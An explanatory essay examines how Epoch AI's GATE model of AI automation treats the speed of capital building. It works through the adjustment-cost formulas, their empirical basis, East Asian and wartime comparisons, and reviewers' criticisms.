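Erdil and Besiroglu gave Patel a doubling time of about a year without basing it on China. Besiroglu started from an AI chip that costs about $30,000 and does roughly as much computation as a human brain. If the chip ran software as capable as a person and earned $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself within months. This is a payback time like Shulman's, and it covers only the chip.

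### Machines and customers from abroad

The East Asian economies could import some of their machines instead of making them all. Young's methods show how much some of them relied on imports. Young estimated Hong Kong's investment before 1961 from records of imported machinery and equipment. Singapore produced no cement before 1961, so Young used cement imports to estimate how much it had built.

A country in this position can expand its capital without first building a machinery industry, by selling clothes or radios abroad and spending the proceeds on imported looms and generators. The growth of South Korea's capital therefore shows how quickly a country can install equipment, but not how quickly it could make all of that equipment itself.

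Foreign demand also contributed to growth, because selling abroad let manufacturers expand much faster than the rest of the economy. Young calls the growth of the region's manufactured exports virtually unprecedented. In South Korea, manufacturing output grew by 20.4 percent a year from 1966 to 1970, while services grew by 11.8 percent. A self-reproducing economy would have less room for such imbalances because its industries must expand together.

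Trade slowed these countries in one way, because they had to export or borrow before they could import. An automated economy that made everything itself would avoid that delay, but it would need a complete set of industries. Patel imagined robot factories multiplying in the desert like a new Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing city. Erdil doubted that a self-sufficient economy could be so small, because making computer chips alone takes materials from all over the world. Besiroglu thought it would be much more efficient for AI to use existing supply chains and markets.

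An automated economy could rely on trade at first, but not for as long as South Korea did. Suppose an economy starts with 1 percent of the output of the rest of the world, which grows by 3 percent a year. If the smaller economy grows by 10 percent a year, it catches up in about 70 years. If it doubles every year, it catches up in about seven years. By then, the rest of the world could supply only a small part of the machines the automated economy needs for its next doubling.

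## What does Epoch's GATE model assume about how fast capital can be built?

In *GATE*, an economy can add machines and buildings at any speed, but each one costs more the faster the economy adds them. Economists call the extra expense adjustment costs. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who released the model in March 2025, based their estimates of these costs on British investment data, the time chip companies take to build factories, and their own judgment. They did not use wartime production or East Asian growth.

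### How investment leads to more investment

GATE covers the world economy from 2025 onward. Investment pays for more computer chips and for research that makes chips and AI software more efficient. Epoch AI measures the combined result as effective compute, the number of calculations the world's AI hardware can do, adjusted for improvements in software. Some of this computing power trains more capable AI systems and the rest runs them.

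In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used in training. By default, AI can do every task once training has used about 10^36.5 calculations, and automation starts to spread at about a millionth of that amount. About 10 percent of tasks count as automated from the start, and each tenfold increase in training compute past the point where automation starts to spread adds roughly another 15 percent.

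The running AI systems act as additional workers. Together with human workers and ordinary capital, such as factories and buildings, they determine the world's output. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, choosing the mix that gives people the most benefit over time. When automation raises output, the planner has more to invest in further automation.

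### The price of building quickly

For ordinary capital, the model uses two equations. The first tracks the size of the stock:

change in K per year = I − d × K

K is the value of all ordinary capital, I is the value of new capital installed in a year, and d is the share that wears out, 6.5 percent by default. The second equation gives the cost of installing it:

S = I + a × I² / (2 × K)

S is the amount the planner can spend, a is the adjustment timescale in years, and the last term is the adjustment cost. *GATE* describes a as roughly the time in which an economy could double its capital without serious adjustment costs.

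The model starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and a timescale of one year. Installing another $45 trillion (10 percent) in a year costs $47.25 trillion, including an adjustment cost of $2.25 trillion. Installing another $450 trillion (100 percent) in a year costs $675 trillion, including an adjustment cost of $225 trillion. Expanding ten times as fast therefore raises the adjustment cost a hundredfold.

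World output at the start is only $110 trillion, so the planner could not double the capital stock in a year even without adjustment costs. If all output went into ordinary capital, and output grew in step with it, the stock would double in about 4.5 years with adjustment costs and 3.9 years without them. At first, then, the small size of output relative to capital limits how fast capital can grow much more than adjustment costs do.

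Epoch AI's documentation overstates these adjustment costs. In its example, the planner spends a sum equal to the whole capital stock in one year and loses "around 70%" of the money to them. By the formula, the loss is about 27 percent. The 70 percent seems to be the share that becomes capital.

Costs rise much faster for computing hardware:

S = Q / (c × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H / Q)^c − 1]

Here Q is the stock of hardware, measured in calculations per year, and H is the number of calculations per year that a dollar of new hardware provides. I is the value of the new hardware at normal prices, and S is again total spending. The exponent c sets how steeply costs rise. By default, c is 4 and a is two years.

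The table shows what the planner pays for each dollar's worth of new capital at the default settings.

| New capital installed in a year, as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | Computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30 percent | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50 percent | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100 percent | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| 200 percent | $2.00 | $39.00 |

These shares include replacements. In the model, 30 percent of computing hardware wears out or fails each year, so the planner pays 2.3 times the normal price just to keep the stock from shrinking.

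### Where the speed limits come from

| Assumption | Default | Range users can choose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale for ordinary capital | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years | Statistical estimates, including one for Britain from 1970 to 2000 |
| Shape of costs for ordinary capital | Rise with the square of investment | None | Common practice in economics |
| Timescale for computing hardware | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories, 1990 to 2020 |
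| Exponent for computing hardware | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgment |

For ordinary capital, *GATE* cites a study by Charlotta Groth that put the timescale at about one to three years for the British economy. It also cites later work by Groth and Hashmat Khan, whose estimates range from roughly 0.1 to 10 years depending on the data and the formula. Epoch AI uses one year, the low end of Groth's British range, and calls this a rough estimate. Users can't choose a value from the upper half of that range.

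The choice of timescale would matter a great deal in a fully automated economy. Suppose such an economy's annual output equaled the value of its capital stock, about four times today's ratio of output to capital, and it reinvested everything. With GATE's formula and rate of wear, its capital would double in 9 months at a timescale of 0.1 years, a little over 12 months at the default, 17 months at three years, and 28 months at ten years.

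Estimates based on British companies between 1970 and 2000 can show the cost of moderate changes in investment, but using them for a yearly doubling of factories assumes that the same formula holds at speeds far outside the data. Costs might rise more steeply once every supplier was short of capacity.

The chip-factory figures come from a report by John VerWey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The factories took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI used this delay to set a cost, but the model has no construction delay. Its planner can double the world's computing hardware in a year by paying ten times the normal price.

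Construction times alone also do not show how fast chip output can grow. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and a shift to more powerful models made up the rest. Chip factories take longer than three months to build, so the extra chips must have come from plants that already existed or were nearly finished. But one supplier's quarterly shipments do not show how fast the world's stock is growing, so they do not directly test the two-year timescale.

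Epoch AI cites no data for the exponent of 4. It argues that the chip industry relies on specialized machines and materials that are hard to produce in larger quantities, so costs should rise more steeply than for ordinary capital. The paper lists the adjustment costs for computing hardware among its highly uncertain inputs.

The historical evidence Epoch AI uses for these settings comes from British peacetime investment and chip-factory construction, not from wartime production or East Asian catch-up growth. GATE came out a year before Epoch AI's robot study and uses none of its wartime cases. East Asian growth came up only afterward, when Potlogea and Ho compared one of the model's results with it. It would therefore be wrong to cite GATE as evidence that past mobilizations or growth miracles support very fast growth.

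### Growth with and without frictions

When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported that growth in the model during automation was 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which would double output in a little over three years if sustained. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

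They call the figure for 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas one of the largest actual commitments was $500 billion. The documentation explains that the planner chooses the investment that most benefits people in the long run, which may be very different from what companies do.

Epoch AI built three optional frictions to make the results less extreme:

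- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate. In the published run, they start out believing there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks.

With all three frictions switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, which doubles output in about six years. Growth still exceeds 30 percent around the point of full automation. Potlogea and Ho's figures combine the frictions, so they do not show how investor uncertainty and immobile workers would affect growth without the research friction. The research friction barely changes AI investment in 2025, but adding uncertainty cuts it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

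In GATE's equations, automation raises output less when displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labor on 40 percent of tasks. If all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the economy's effective labor would be about 3.7 times what it would be without automation. If none moved, it would be only 2.2 times as large. With the same stock of ordinary capital, output would be about 2.3 times as large in the first case and 1.7 times in the second.

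The settings Epoch AI considers most important are the amount of training needed for full automation, the range over which automation spreads, and the returns to research on hardware and software. Adjustment costs are not among them, so the 23 percent figure probably depends more on how quickly AI learns to do people's work than on how quickly anyone can build factories.

### Why GATE gives no robot doubling time

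Epoch AI assumes in GATE that AI systems can replace people at every task using computing power alone, but acknowledges that in practice they would also need equipment such as robots. In the model, a warehouse worker and an accountant differ only if their tasks take different amounts of computing power to automate, and the planner never has to build robots to replace the warehouse worker.

GATE includes factories only as part of ordinary capital, which also includes houses, offices and roads. It can be used to calculate how fast the total value of that capital grows, but not how long factories take to produce their own replacements, because it does not track which industries supply which machines. Binder's tables of 398 industries include those supply links. A doubling time calculated from GATE's growth rates would be for the dollar value of world output.

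Epoch AI also warns that GATE is especially likely to predict poorly near and after full automation, which is when an industrial explosion would take place. For example, once AI can do every task, the model's planner stops training new systems, because training mainly serves to automate more tasks. In reality, more capable systems might still be very valuable. Epoch AI recommends using the model to understand the general course of automation and considers its numbers much less reliable.

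### What reviewers said

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who admired the model and recommended that a journal publish it. Golub called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for the reasoning behind the formulas, especially the one for ordinary capital. The published paper cites evidence for the size of these costs but justifies the form of the formulas only as standard practice. Golub did not ask for the formulas to be removed, because writing them down gives economists a starting point for debate.

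Golub's larger concern was that GATE holds constant how well people and AI complement each other. An AI system that now helps an experienced worker might later supervise or replace that worker, which could change the model's results. The paper acknowledges that these relationships will probably change over time and cites the same research Golub recommended.

A second reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought the model too cautious. He asked whether AI could greatly change how fast companies build chip factories, and argued that the model in effect ignores AI that outperforms people. The adjustment timescales support his criticism because they stay the same throughout a run, so an economy full of AI engineers faces the same penalty for building quickly as today's economy does.

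The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the GATE paper in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Before going into detail, both put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that the world could overcome obstacles to expansion, such as those in housing and clinical trials, in two years. Benzell pointed out that growth this fast would have to include people who mine ore by hand. These objections are largely unaddressed in GATE, because its formula makes houses as easy to add as machine tools.

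Potlogea and Ho replied that critics object from both directions. Skeptics say the model leaves out robotics, the slow spread of new technology and the market power of large companies. Some AI researchers say it leaves out software that rapidly improves itself. The model also omits progress in technologies other than AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should not be nearly certain whether growth will exceed 30 percent a year this century. That caution is reasonable given the model's many gaps, but omissions on both sides do not show that its estimate lies near the middle, because one omission could have a much larger effect than the rest.

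### How a war could test the adjustment costs

The test described here is a suggestion and does not come from Epoch AI or its reviewers. A wartime investment boom could supply what the British data lack, which is evidence from an economy building very fast. Rearranging the formula for ordinary capital gives

a = 2 × (P − 1) / x

where P is the cost of new plants divided by what the same plants would have cost at an unhurried pace, and x is the amount installed in a year as a share of the existing stock. In an invented example, an industry installs new plants equal to 50 percent of its stock in a year and pays 40 percent more than usual for them. The timescale is then 2 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 1.6 years.

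The American Defense Plant Corporation would be a good place to start, because it paid for factories in many industries at once. Researchers could compare the inflation-adjusted cost of its plants with that of similar ones from the late 1930s. Total manufacturing capital grew by perhaps 12 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. After adding 6.5 percent a year to replace worn-out capital, GATE's default timescale implies that plants should have cost about 9 percent more than usual, while a timescale of three years implies 28 percent more and ten years implies 92 percent more.

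Comparing industries that expanded at different speeds would test the formula's shape. If GATE is right, an industry that expanded five times as fast as another should have paid five times the percentage premium. A steeper increase would suggest that ordinary capital needs a higher exponent, as computing hardware already has in the model.

Prices alone would understate the difficulty of building quickly, because customers of the machine-tool makers also waited six to 12 months for deliveries. Researchers would have to estimate a construction lag as well. War plants were also cheaper than they would have been if the whole economy had been expanding at the same rate, because they took steel and workers from civilian industries. An estimate of building costs based on the 1940s would therefore be closer to a minimum for a self-reproducing economy run by people, though robots working around the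 clock might build for less.
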